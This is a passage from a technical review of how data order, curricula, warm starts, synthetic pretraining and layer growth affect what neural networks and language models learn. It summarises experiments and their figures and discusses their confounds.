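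The two schedules differ in their mix of sequences as well as the order. Over the whole run, about 33 per cent of the imbalanced sequences were copy-first, compared with 50 per cent of the balanced ones, so the imbalanced networks had less practice on one task and more on the other.

Copy-first training gave similar results to copy-last training, so it doesn't matter which task comes first. Another control kept the mixture at 15 to 85 throughout training. All five networks still generalised, though more slowly, and overrefused less than the balanced networks, so the mixture does not have to change during training.

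One explanation is that an uneven mixture makes the network learn the tasks one after the other, even when the data have no particular order. The successful networks trained on a balanced mixture learned both at about the same time. This explanation fits Saxe and colleagues' linear network, which learns the stronger pattern in the data first. But the unequal amounts of training on each task might also matter in themselves. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the mixture from 90 per cent copy-last to 90 per cent copy-first, so that both tasks get equal training, and then finishing all runs on the same mixture.

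### Rule-breaking sentences early or late

In a second experiment, Bruijns and colleagues did match total exposure. They trained four-layer transformers on an artificial language of short profiles, such as "This person is named Bob, lives in Paris, speaks French". Five rules restricted the combinations; one might require anyone named Bob to be a builder. With the balanced schedule, 40 per cent of the sentences broke a rule throughout training. With the imbalanced schedule, the share rose from 5 to 80 per cent but also averaged 40. All the networks then trained for 200 epochs on sentences that broke no rules.

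After this last phase, both groups almost never broke a rule when they generated sentences freely. But when the researchers used prompts that triggered a particular rule, such as "This person is named Bob and works as a", the balanced networks gave more probability to forbidden completions than the other group did.

A third group had the imbalanced schedule in reverse, so its share of rule-breaking sentences fell from 80 to 5 per cent. It broke fewer rules than the imbalanced group just before the final phase, but afterwards it did worse, and was no better than networks whose share had been 80 per cent all along. The imbalanced group did about as well as networks whose share had been only 5 per cent. The imbalanced and reversed groups saw the same total number of rule-breaking sentences and finished on the same data, so comparing them is a cleaner test of order than the copying experiment.

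The networks also differed internally. To apply a rule, a network has to use information about the trigger word, in this case "Bob", at the last position. First-layer attention contributed more to this in the imbalanced networks, and blocking it caused more rule-breaking in them than in the balanced networks. Under both schedules, the first layer's attention weights settled earlier than those of other layers, which may be why the early data influenced them so strongly. Rule processing was therefore more localised in the imbalanced networks, though this does not mean they had separable circuits for following and breaking rules.

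### A mixed record for curricula

In the early 1990s, Elman proposed "starting small", the idea that networks should begin with easy material, after training recurrent networks on English sentences of increasing complexity. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) summarises two later results. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2009 that going from easy to difficult examples could speed up learning and improve generalisation. But in 2021 Wu and colleagues ran thousands of ordering experiments and found only marginal benefits on clean data when training continued to convergence. According to Bruijns and colleagues, such curricula have not become an established part of training for leading language models.

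Most of this work tested whether a curriculum improves performance, but order can also change what a network learns easily. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, trained small models on 96 artificial languages that differed only in word order. Some models saw the sentences in random order, and others started with three-word sentences and moved up to eight-word ones. The pattern of how well the models predicted each language was less similar between the two schedules than between runs of the same schedule with different random seeds. For one type of recurrent network tested on short sentences, the correlation between the schedules was only 0.04.

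This comparison has a baseline for how much models differ between random seeds, but the models did not share a final phase of training. In the last stage of the curriculum, most sentences had eight words, and the curriculum models were worse at predicting short sentences. Some of the difference may therefore come from what the models saw last.

### Sorting 300 billion tokens

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested order on a much larger scale. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. At 1 billion parameters, they compared only random order and sorting by verb variety. Every order used the same text samples.

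At each checkpoint, the researchers computed 14 summary measures of the weights, including norms (overall size) and singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix amplifies different input patterns. They then fitted a *hidden Markov model*, which represents training as being in one of a few hidden states at any time, to infer when it moved between them. In the models with 14 million parameters, training went through the same states whatever the order of the data, but spent different amounts of time in each.

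Order had a greater effect on the stability of small models. With random order, gradients were noisier in models of up to 70 million parameters. In models of up to 160 million, the output layer's weights suddenly became concentrated in a few directions late in training, and the loss rose. The sorted orders did not produce this concentration. The differences were much smaller at 410 million parameters, and there was no sign in the 1-billion-parameter models that the differences return at larger sizes.

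Some grammatical abilities also depended on the order of the data. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the model with 410 million parameters. These differences are hard to attribute to linguistic difficulty, because sorting also changed when the models saw each source of text. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more code near the start and more general web text near the end. The models also finished training on different texts, with no final period on the same data.

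### Could these measures detect separable circuits?

Elgaar and Amiri found common phases, but their measures could easily have missed a difference like the separate pathways in the copying networks. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one for each task, and two units. In one network, each task has its own unit, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). In another, the units have weights (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so both units serve both tasks. The two weight matrices have the same singular values, 1 and 1, and the same sum of squares. But removing a unit disables one task in the first network and damages both in the second.

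The sum of the absolute weights does differ, at 2 for the first network and about 2.8 for the second. Elgaar and Amiri included a measure of this kind, but in a model with millions of weights it changes for many other reasons. To find separable circuits, researchers would need to use ablation or patching on tasks chosen in advance. Elgaar and Amiri's curricula also didn't keep two conflicting tasks apart, so there was less reason to expect separate circuits. The experiments therefore don't show whether the effect on circuits also shrinks as models grow.

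### Aiming a curriculum at one circuit

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, designed a curriculum to help a model form a circuit like the one behind induction heads, which links neighbouring tokens, matches and copies. They used a checkpoint saved while the circuit was still forming to estimate how much each training text would affect the components that do the matching. They then began training on 1.2 billion tokens of selected text and continued with ordinary sampling.

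In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, this early phase took up just over 1 per cent of a 100-billion-token run. After 82 billion tokens, the model matched the validation score that an ordinary run reached at its end, and it stayed ahead to the end, although both runs used the same texts overall. In a separate test with 160 million parameters, the researchers varied only the order of the texts. Starting with texts that exercised the linking and matching steps together, then concentrating on matching, worked better than mixing the texts or reversing the order. The gains appeared in mathematics and code but not in web text.

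A short early curriculum can therefore have a lasting effect on performance in a model with more than a billion parameters. Its effect on internal organisation is less certain. The model that formed the circuit early might just be further along the same path as the ordinary one. If so, the two should differ little internally when compared at equal loss instead of after equal training.

### Safety data from the start or later

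In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when a language model first saw material about harmful content. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. This material included harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers, and example conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some versions, a special tag also marked harmful text. The researchers introduced the material at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or never. Until then, the models saw only safe text.

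Linear probes on the last layer's activations separated safe from harmful text more accurately in models that had started training on safety material earlier. The difference was slight without the tags and clearer with them. All the models that received safety material trained on the same kind of mixture for the final 240 billion tokens, so the difference does not come only from what they saw last.

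However, an earlier start also means more safety material. A model that started at the beginning trained on 600 billion tokens of data with safety material mixed in, and one that started at 60 per cent trained on only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that started after 20 or 60 per cent. This is a reasonable defence of their claim about behaviour, but not of the probe result, because the models with the most safety material did have the clearest separation. An earlier start also gave the models more direct practice in recognising harmful text, through the tagged data. Using the same amount of safety material in every run and changing only when it appears would remove the confound.

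### Facts and questions about them

In the copying experiment, networks that learned both tasks together solved them with a shared circuit, which made it harder to change one task alone. In other cases, developers want a shared circuit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, together with questions and answers about half of those people. They then tested the models with questions about the other half, for whom the models had seen only biographies.

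When biographies and questions were mixed throughout training, the models answered 86.6 per cent of these questions correctly. When the models learned all the biographies first and the questions afterwards, they answered 9.7 per cent correctly, although they had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. The mixed data contained four question entries for every biography, so order was not the only difference.

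Each biography gave its facts in a fixed order, so the model could predict a person's employer from the facts that came before it, such as the birth date and university. In the middle of a biography, the name and these earlier facts both identify the employer, much like the two cues that always agree. Probes showed that the model trained in two stages had mostly learned to use the earlier facts, which are absent when a question contains only the name. Accuracy on the birth date, which came straight after the name, was 33 per cent, far higher than on most other facts.

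When the training data included five biographies of each person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy after two-stage training rose from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent. Nearly every fact could then be recovered with probes as soon as the model had processed the person's name. The order of training therefore mattered most when the model could learn a solution from the data that worked for biographies but not for questions.

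Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found a similar gap when they fine-tuned existing models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. Models given mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher on unseen questions than models trained in two stages, although both had stored the biographies and learned to answer the training questions. The researchers then compared a model's activations for a fact in a biography with its activations for a question about the same fact. For one type of fact, the two were similar enough to support recall in 76 per cent of cases after mixed training, but in only 20 per cent after two-stage training. Biographies and questions also helped to change more of the same weights in mixed training than in two-stage training.

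Both lines of work suggest that networks tend to use shared machinery for things they learn together. This helps when a network needs a stored fact to answer many different questions, but it is a problem when learning to refuse one request affects answers to another.

### A trace of when the model learned something

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that a model's activations can reveal when it learned about something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, in six stages. Each stage used questions and answers about a different group of people, whose names the researchers had replaced with random strings. They then prompted the model with a new kind of question about each string and averaged the activations for each group. Along one direction in activation space, the six averages lay in the order of training. Linear probes could distinguish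 people in the first stage from those in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even for people the probes had not been trained on.

The direction mostly reflects how recently the model saw a group. Repeating one stage at the end moved its average to the most recent position. The amount of training matters too, since tripling the length of a stage pushed its average further in the same direction. Differences in overall activation size or in the model's confidence could not fully explain the effect.

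The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together, so that nothing in the data distinguished the groups. Probe accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, mostly in the first few epochs, and then stayed almost level. In a model trained on mixed data from the start, probe accuracy was 50 per cent, the level expected by chance. The order of the stages had therefore left a small trace that lasted until the end of the experiment.

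The cause of the trace is unknown. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent leaves a distinction in place when it does not interfere with the task. They also trained without weight decay, which might have removed the trace. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

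## Starting from weights trained on something else

A curriculum changes the order of the data within one training run. Engineers can also start a run from the weights that an earlier run produced, which is called a warm start. This often harms image classifiers, even though further training can change any unhelpful weight. Language models, however, often benefit from a short first phase of training on artificial symbols that include no words.

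### Half of the images, then all of them

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) randomly split a set of images in half. They trained a network on one half until it converged, then on the whole set. They trained another network on the whole set from random weights, so both finished with the same data and objective. The table gives the networks' accuracy on new images (fresh start / warm start) when trained with the Adam optimiser.

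| Data | ResNet | Three-layer MLP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% / 74.4% | 39.4% / 36.1% | 33.8% / 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% / 35.0% | 11.6% / 9.9% | 10.2% / 9.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% / 93.5% | 76.7% / 69.4% | 22.4% / 22.2% |

The accuracies are low partly because the researchers didn't use data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the ResNets' accuracies differed by 3.6 percentage points, while the standard deviation across runs with the same schedule was less than 1 point. Logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima, was hardly affected.

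Both halves of the data contain the same kind of image, so the damage here can't come from misleading early data, which is how Achille and colleagues explained the damage from blurred images. A few epochs on half of the data were enough to lower the final accuracy. When images arrived 1,000 at a time and the network trained to convergence after each batch, the gap widened as the data grew.

Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap between warm-started and freshly initialized networks, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch. The final weights in those runs correlated only weakly with their starting weights, so the networks had apparently lost what they learned in the first phase. Penalizing large weights helped both kinds of network, but a gap between them remained.

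### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams found a simple remedy, which they called *shrink and perturb*. Before each new round of training, every weight *θ* becomes

*θ*_new = *λθ*_old + *p*

where *λ* is between 0 and 1 and *p* is a small random number. In practice, they take the noise from a newly initialised network, scaled down. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes this version as *λθ* + *γθ*_init and uses *λ* = 0.4 and *γ* = 0.1. In the experiment with 1,000 new images per round, *λ* = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch and took much less time.

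Shrinking a network's weights makes it less confident without changing its answers. In a ReLU network with *L* layers and no bias terms or normalisation, multiplying every weight by *λ* multiplies the final scores by *λ*^*L*. Suppose a three-layer network scores the correct one of two classes 10 points above the other. It gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.00005, so the example produces almost no error signal. With *λ* = 0.6, the lead shrinks to 2.16 points and the wrong class gets a probability of about 0.10, so the network still answers correctly but can learn from the example again.

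Without shrinking, the new images dominate training in warm-started networks because their gradients are much larger than those from images the network has already fitted. Shrinking the weights brought the two closer together. The two-cue network likewise got no error signal from data it already fitted. Ash and Adams suggest that the first round of training may rule out the solutions that would most naturally explain the full data, and that balanced gradients make them reachable again. But they compared accuracy, weights and gradients, so their results don't identify any feature that the warm-started networks lack.

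### Inactive units and growing weights

Repeated changes of task can do more serious damage. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in succession, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks classified up to 88 per cent of new images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear classifier, and some did worse. This *loss of plasticity* differs from catastrophic forgetting because the network loses its ability to learn new tasks rather than its skill at old ones.

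In another experiment, a ResNet was given five new image classes at a time while it kept training on all the old ones. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. How well it recognised each class was unrelated to the order in which the classes were added.

Dohare and colleagues found that as networks lost plasticity, many units became inactive for almost every input, the activations varied in fewer directions, and in a reinforcement learning experiment the weights kept growing. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, occasionally replaces one of the least-used units with a new random one. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it adds nothing to the network's output at first. In the ResNet's last layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one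 unit every 200 updates, and it eliminated the loss of plasticity.

Inactive units are a less convincing explanation for the warm-start gap. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 10, 50 or 100 per cent of CIFAR-10 in the first phase. Having more inactive units after a smaller first phase did not reliably mean a larger gap. Also, Ash and Adams' networks generalised less well but could still fit every training image, which suggests that they had not lost the ability to learn.

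Lyle and colleagues instead attribute the gap to early features that the network fails to overwrite, and they link this failure to the size of the weights. If multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the network's output, as is roughly true with normalisation layers, what matters is the size of each step relative to the weights. For ordinary gradient descent, the *effective learning rate* is

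effective rate = *η* / ‖*θ*‖²

where *η* is the chosen learning rate and ‖*θ*‖ is the root sum of squares of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter. This suggests another reason why shrink and perturb works. Apart from the added noise, shrinking the weights to 0.4 of their size raises the effective rate by a factor of 6.25.

To test their account, the researchers held the size of the weights constant and raised the learning rate again when they introduced the new images. The network then reached the same accuracy regardless of what fraction of the data it had started with. In networks whose weights could grow, the updates were about as large but changed the activations less once training included the new images. Holding the weights' size constant and raising the learning rate also triggered grokking in modular addition, even after several hundred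 thousand steps at a learning rate too low to produce it. Early features in these networks therefore persist because later updates change the network too little to replace them.

Only some of these changes are visible in a representation. Recorded activations are enough to count the inactive units and the directions of variation. Weight growth may not show up, because normalisation can cancel its effect and CKA is unaffected by overall scale. The imbalance between gradients can't be measured from activations alone, because it also depends on the loss.

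### Brackets before English

A language model can benefit from training first on meaningless data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) started by training models on strings of brackets. Their most useful artificial language had many types of bracket. Every opening bracket needed a matching closing one, but pairs could cross, as in "([{])}". To predict such strings, a model has to track which brackets are still open.

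Researchers trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on about 30 million tokens of brackets and then on ordinary web text. After 1.10 billion tokens in total, including the brackets, it reached the same loss that a model trained only on text reached after 1.63 billion. It therefore needed 33 per cent fewer tokens, with each bracket token replacing about 17 tokens of text. The model trained on brackets first was also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

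The benefit depended on the rule for matching brackets. In smaller models, training first on random strings made the later loss worse. Strings with the same frequencies of one-, two- and three-symbol sequences as the brackets, but without the matching rule, helped less than real brackets. Too much bracket training was also harmful. The best amount was 500 steps, followed by 10,000 on text.

### Do the same attention heads still matter?

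Hu and colleagues suspected that the model reuses attention heads from the first phase to process the structure of sentences. They tested this in five steps:

1. Train a model on brackets.
2. Search for the half of its attention heads that best preserves its performance on brackets, and record which heads they are.
3. Restore all the heads and train the complete model on text.
4. Keep only the recorded heads, and ablate the others by replacing their outputs with averages.
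5. Measure the loss on text and the accuracy on grammar, then compare them with the results for random halves and for the half that the search rejected.

The recorded heads did considerably better than a random half, which they should not have done if the first phase had only put the weights at a convenient size. The rejected half did poorly. The complete model did better than the recorded heads alone, so heads outside the recorded half had also become useful. Removing those other heads hurt the model more on word forms than on syntax, which fits the idea that the bracket heads mainly handle structure.

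This is good evidence that the heads that mattered for brackets also mattered later for English, but weaker evidence that they perform the same operation in both. A head that is already strong when training on English begins may learn a new role sooner than other heads, like the dominant induction head in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Some layers may also matter more in any model. One could test this by keeping only the heads in the same positions in a model never trained on brackets. If they outperformed random halves of the heads there too, their position would explain part of the result.

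### Which components carry the benefit?

Another way to locate the benefit is to reset one type of component to random weights between the two phases, as Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) did in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all change state by the same rule, based on their neighbours' states. For each sequence, the researchers made a new rule from a small random neural network and recorded how a 12 × 12 grid developed. A model can predict such a sequence only by working out the rule from the earlier grids.

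They trained on 164 million tokens of these grids, then on text. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this lowered *perplexity* by about 6 per cent, and the improvement lasted through 98 billion tokens of text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The ordinary model needed 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same perplexity as its final value.

Resetting the attention weights after the first phase removed most of the benefit. Resetting the MLPs improved results on web text, so what they had learned about grids was hurting performance there. On computer code, resetting the MLPs made almost no difference.

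Lee and colleagues also counted heads with the attention pattern of induction heads. Models trained on grids had 22 times as many as randomly initialised models. Training on grids alone can therefore produce such heads, but this result doesn't show that they persist through training on text. Ordinary language models form induction heads early in training, so it would be informative to compare against a text-only model at the end of the run. Having these heads in advance may also not be enough to help. Hu and colleagues tried first training on a language in which each string consists of a sequence and its exact copy. Induction heads seem well suited to this task, but the training gave no benefit, however long the first phase lasted.

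Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, came to a different conclusion about natural language. They first trained models on simple procedures, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, and then kept only the attention weights or only the MLP weights. The attention weights were more useful for pure code, and the MLP weights were more useful for natural language. A model that started with all the transferred weights needed 55 per cent of the usual web text to match an ordinary model's loss, while one that started with only the MLP weights needed 42 per cent.

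The two results on web text are hard to reconcile completely. The models differed in size, and sorting lists may teach the MLPs something more useful for language than grids do. Jiang and colleagues found that components transferred from the same model can help or hinder independently of one another. In a small transformer that had to look up one of 30 stored values, accuracy was 11 per cent without a first phase of training, 19 per cent after transferring a whole model trained to remove duplicates, and 89 per cent after transferring only that model's attention weights.

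This benefit depends little on the size of the weights, unlike the warm-start problem in images. Accuracy fell sharply when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. A reset test shows only which components are useful at the moment of transfer, and later training on text may move the same function into other components.

### Equal loss, different abilities

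Reaching a given loss sooner does not necessarily mean a lasting difference. Models that predict text equally well but have different abilities are stronger evidence of a lasting difference, and *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* reports such a case. Its abstract pretraining data listed operations on a *stack*, a memory from which only the newest item can be removed. If a sequence adds A and B, removes one item and adds C, the stack contains A and C. In a *queue*, where the oldest item is removed first, the same operations leave B and C.

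Researchers trained models with 135 million parameters first on stacks, then on 2.7 billion tokens of text. These models predicted text about as well as ordinary models. But after fine-tuning on questions that require several steps of reasoning, they scored up to 3.9 points higher on a 100-point measure of how well their answers matched the correct ones, averaged over three pretraining seeds and three fine-tuning seeds. The gains occurred on questions where each step depended on the previous one, not on those that required combining or comparing separate facts. Models trained first on queues had a similar loss on text but gave worse answers than models with no first phase. The advantage of stacks persisted at every checkpoint the researchers fine-tuned.

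Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, tracked the effects of a first training phase for much longer and also examined the models' internals. They trained a model with 254 million parameters to supply the next step of a proof, using about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text. Other models started with brackets or simple procedures instead, or had no artificial data.

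| First phase | Final perplexity | Accuracy on 17 simple tasks | Relative drop after deleting 40% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Simple procedures | 11.09 | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Formal logic | 11.07 | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The model trained first on brackets and the one trained first on logic had the same perplexity, but the logic model scored 7 points higher on the tasks, which came from Liu and colleagues' study of how skills emerge. Cheng and colleagues kept only the tasks on which at least one model with an artificial first phase reached 80 per cent. This rule would exclude any task on which only the ordinary model reached 80 per cent, so it may exaggerate the other models' advantage over it.

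The researchers scored each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activation it receives, then deleted the weights with the lowest scores. With about a third of its weights deleted, the logic model was still as accurate as the intact ordinary model. This is partly because it started out more accurate, so the relative drop in the table is a fairer comparison.

The logic model's activations were also concentrated in fewer directions. Cheng and colleagues measured this with *RankMe*, an effective number of dimensions:

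RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the variance along direction *i*. Two directions with equal shares give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The logic model had the lowest values through the middle and later stages of training. Its middle layers were also less similar to the ordinary model's, as measured by CKA, than those of the other two models were. The researchers think that this organisation makes the model easier to compress, but they did not change the concentration on its own to see whether compressibility followed.

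The study's main weakness is that it included only one full run for each first phase. The researchers also trained three seeds of each model for 10 billion tokens and found that the pattern of similarity between a model's own layers hardly varied across seeds. But that check does not establish how much two ordinary models differ, or how much task accuracy and compressibility vary by chance.

### Why old weights help in one case and harm in another

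Low-dimensional activations went with better abilities in the logic model, but with a declining ability to learn in Dohare and colleagues' networks. The two studies calculated rank differently, and either measure can also fall for different reasons. It can fall because units become inactive and carry no information, or because two features have unequal shares, such as 0.9 and 0.1, in which case a linear probe can still read both. So a low rank doesn't show whether a network's history has harmed it.

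Similarity between the old and new data doesn't predict the outcome either, since training first on half of the same image set did harm, while training first on brackets helped. The amount of new data matters more in some cases. Ash and Adams also started networks from weights trained on a different image set. The old weights often helped when there were few new images, but starting from random weights frequently became better once there were enough.

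The opposite results may come partly from memorisation. The image networks saw the same pictures many times and had already fitted half of the second phase's data when it began. The language models moved to text they had never seen, so all of it produced an error signal. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because a few epochs on half of the images were enough to do damage, probably before the networks had memorised them.

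The experiments also stopped training at different points. The image networks trained until they converged, so a head start could not improve their final accuracy. The language models stopped after a fixed number of tokens, while their loss was still falling, so faster learning improved their final results. Some of the savings in tokens may therefore shrink in longer runs. A head start doesn't explain the stack and logic results well, though, because those models differed in ability from others with about the same loss.

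In the image networks, raising the effective learning rate removed the influence of the first phase. To test whether the same is true of the logic model, engineers could raise the learning rate late in training, then lower it again on the same text for every model. If the models still differed in rank and task accuracy, the first phase would have done more than leave behind features that small weight updates could not erase.

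## Growing or altering the network partway

Most of the networks discussed so far kept the same architecture throughout training. Engineers can also add layers to a network as it learns, or remove a component near the end. If the finished network has the same design as one trained with that design from the start, any difference between the two must come from the path of training or from chance.

### Image generators that started small

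A *generative adversarial network* consists of two networks trained against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real photographs. This training was unstable with large images, so engineers began with tiny ones and enlarged both networks step by step, a method they called *progressive growing*. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) describes a schedule that starts with images of 4 × 4 pixels and moves to 8 × 8, then 16 × 16 and so on, with two layers for each resolution.

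The method caused visible flaws in the images produced by StyleGAN, a generator from NVIDIA. When a generated face turned, its teeth stayed aligned with the camera, and its eyes stuck in one place before jumping to another. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) traced this to the growth schedule. Each resolution had served as the final output for a while, so its layers had learned to produce the sharpest detail possible at that resolution, and they kept doing so after they became intermediate layers.

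Very sharp detail on a coarse grid can't move smoothly. In an image 1,024 pixels wide, one cell of a 32 × 32 layer is 32 pixels wide. If the layer places a tooth by switching on a single cell, the tooth can move only in jumps of 32 pixels. A softer pattern spread over several cells can shift by a fraction of a cell.

StyleGAN2, the redesigned version, has all its layers from the start and adds up images from every resolution. It still learned coarse structure before fine detail, though nothing in its training imposed that order. On faces, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 4.34 to 3.31 (lower is better). This improvement came from the new architecture. When Karras and colleagues switched off growth but kept the old architecture, the score fell only to 4.32, and the images changed more abruptly as the generator's input varied. These scores don't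 measure the sticking, so the evidence for its cause is mostly visual.

### Copying layers into the middle

Researchers usually grow language models by adding layers. A *growth operator* turns a network with *L* layers into one with *L* + *b* layers, where *b* is the block size. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) studied two operators that copy existing layers into the middle of a transformer. Each copy starts with the original layer's weights and the optimiser's record of recent gradients, and then trains separately.

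MIDAS, an earlier method by Saunshi and colleagues, divides the network into blocks of *b* layers and copies the middle block. If the number of blocks is even, it copies the one just before the centre. LIDAS, which Kapl and colleagues introduced, copies the *b* layers around the exact centre, even if they belong to two different blocks. With eight layers and a block size of four, the two rules give different results:

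| Rule | Layers copied | Origin of each layer in the new network |
|---|---|---|
| MIDAS | 1 to 4 | 1 2 3 4 **1 2 3 4** 5 6 7 8 |
| LIDAS | 3 to 6 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 **3 4 5 6** 7 8 |

Both rules keep every layer in the same position within a group of four. The LIDAS network consists of the groups 1 2 3 4, 5 6 3 4 and 5 6 7 8, so old layer 5, which was first in its group, is still first in both groups where it now appears.

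The MIDAS and LIDAS rules first differ when growing an eight-layer model, because a four-layer model has only one block to copy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) therefore forks its larger MIDAS model from the eight-layer checkpoint of its LIDAS model.

### The same loss but better reasoning

Kapl and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on about 400 billion tokens. The grown models started with four layers and gained four at a time until they had 24. Each stage lasted longer than the one before, in proportion to depth. They reached full depth after about 121,000 of the 200,000 steps and needed 22 per cent less compute than the ordinary model.

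| | Ordinary | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Questions about a given text (F1 score) | 29.6 | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| Maths word problems | 13.8% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Reasoning primitives | 34.8% | 40.9% | 47.3% |

The reasoning primitives are small artificial tasks, such as finding the value of *c* after reading "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b".

For the last 79,000 steps, or 39 per cent of the run, all three networks had the same architecture, data mixture and learning rate. This was close to an ideal common relaxation, a shared period of training in which earlier differences could fade. The networks ended with almost the same loss but different abilities.

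The seed baseline is less satisfactory, because the researchers trained each 1.7-billion-parameter model only once. They did train a second seed at 360 million parameters. The ordinary model's score on the reasoning primitives hardly changed, but the MIDAS score rose from 28.2 to 34.1 per cent and the LIDAS score from 31.2 to 37.1. Changing the seed alone moved these two scores by 6 points, which is as large as the advantage of MIDAS in the table. The 12.5-point advantage of LIDAS is more convincing, though two seeds at a smaller size give only a rough idea of how much these scores vary.

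The best way to copy layers is not obvious in advance. In *Landscape-Aware Growing*, Karp, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) grew a trained BERT model from 12 layers to 16 in 30 different ways. They varied where the new layers went, how they were grouped, and whether they were copied or randomly initialized. They then trained all 30 networks for 100,000 steps on the same data in the same order.

A common rule, to disturb the network as little as possible so that its loss hardly rises when it grows, turned out to be poor advice. Networks that growth had disturbed less tended to end up slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between the loss immediately after growth and the final loss. The loss after 5,000 further steps had a correlation of 0.98 with the final loss, and Karp and colleagues could identify the best of the 30 after about 50 steps. They suggest that the network first adapts quickly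 to its new layers and then improves slowly from the point it has reached.

### Do the later layers matter more?

In ordinary transformers, layers in the second half often change the output very little, a problem known as the *curse of depth*. Kapl and colleagues used two kinds of test to see whether growing a network partway through training changes this.

An *early-exit* test shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. The researchers trained a small linear adapter for each layer that converts its activations into the form the output layer takes as input, and read off the prediction. On a variable-assignment task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer.

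This test shows when an answer becomes readable, but not which layers helped to produce it. The *depth score* measures the second by intervention. The researchers remove one layer's contribution at all positions up to some point in the text, and record how much the predicted probabilities change at later positions. If *e*ₗ is this effect for layer *l*, the score is the average layer number, weighted by effect:

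depth score = Σ *l* *e*ₗ / Σ *e*ₗ

For example, four layers with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a depth score of 2, and four layers with equal effects have a score of 2.5. The grown models scored higher than the ordinary model, especially on mathematics. At 360 million parameters the results were less clear, and on one of two data sets only MIDAS scored higher.

Greater use of later layers is not necessary for a better score on the reasoning primitives, so it may not be why the grown models reason better. In the same study, the researchers also trained a model with LN-Scaling, a method that reduces the output of normalisation in deeper layers and is meant to make those layers more useful. This model had a lower depth score than the ordinary model, yet it reached 44.4 per cent on the reasoning primitives, more than MIDAS. On maths word problems it did worse than the ordinary model.

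### Swapping and reversing layers

Kapl and colleagues also swapped neighbouring groups of layers in the finished networks. Swapping two single layers did little harm to any of the models, except near the input. The ordinary model soon deteriorated as the groups got larger, but the grown models lost fairly little accuracy with groups of up to four layers. Swapping groups of eight in the middle reduced the ordinary model to chance, while the grown models stayed above it.

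Order still matters within a block. Reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models much more than swapping pairs or groups of four did, especially when the four layers spanned the boundary between two blocks. The ordinary model tolerated reversals among its later layers better.

This tolerance for swapping shows that neighbouring blocks do similar work. It does not show that the network has separable circuits, which would allow one task to be removed while leaving the others intact. Swapping two identical blocks would change nothing, even if each block served many tasks.

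### Why the copies still resemble each other

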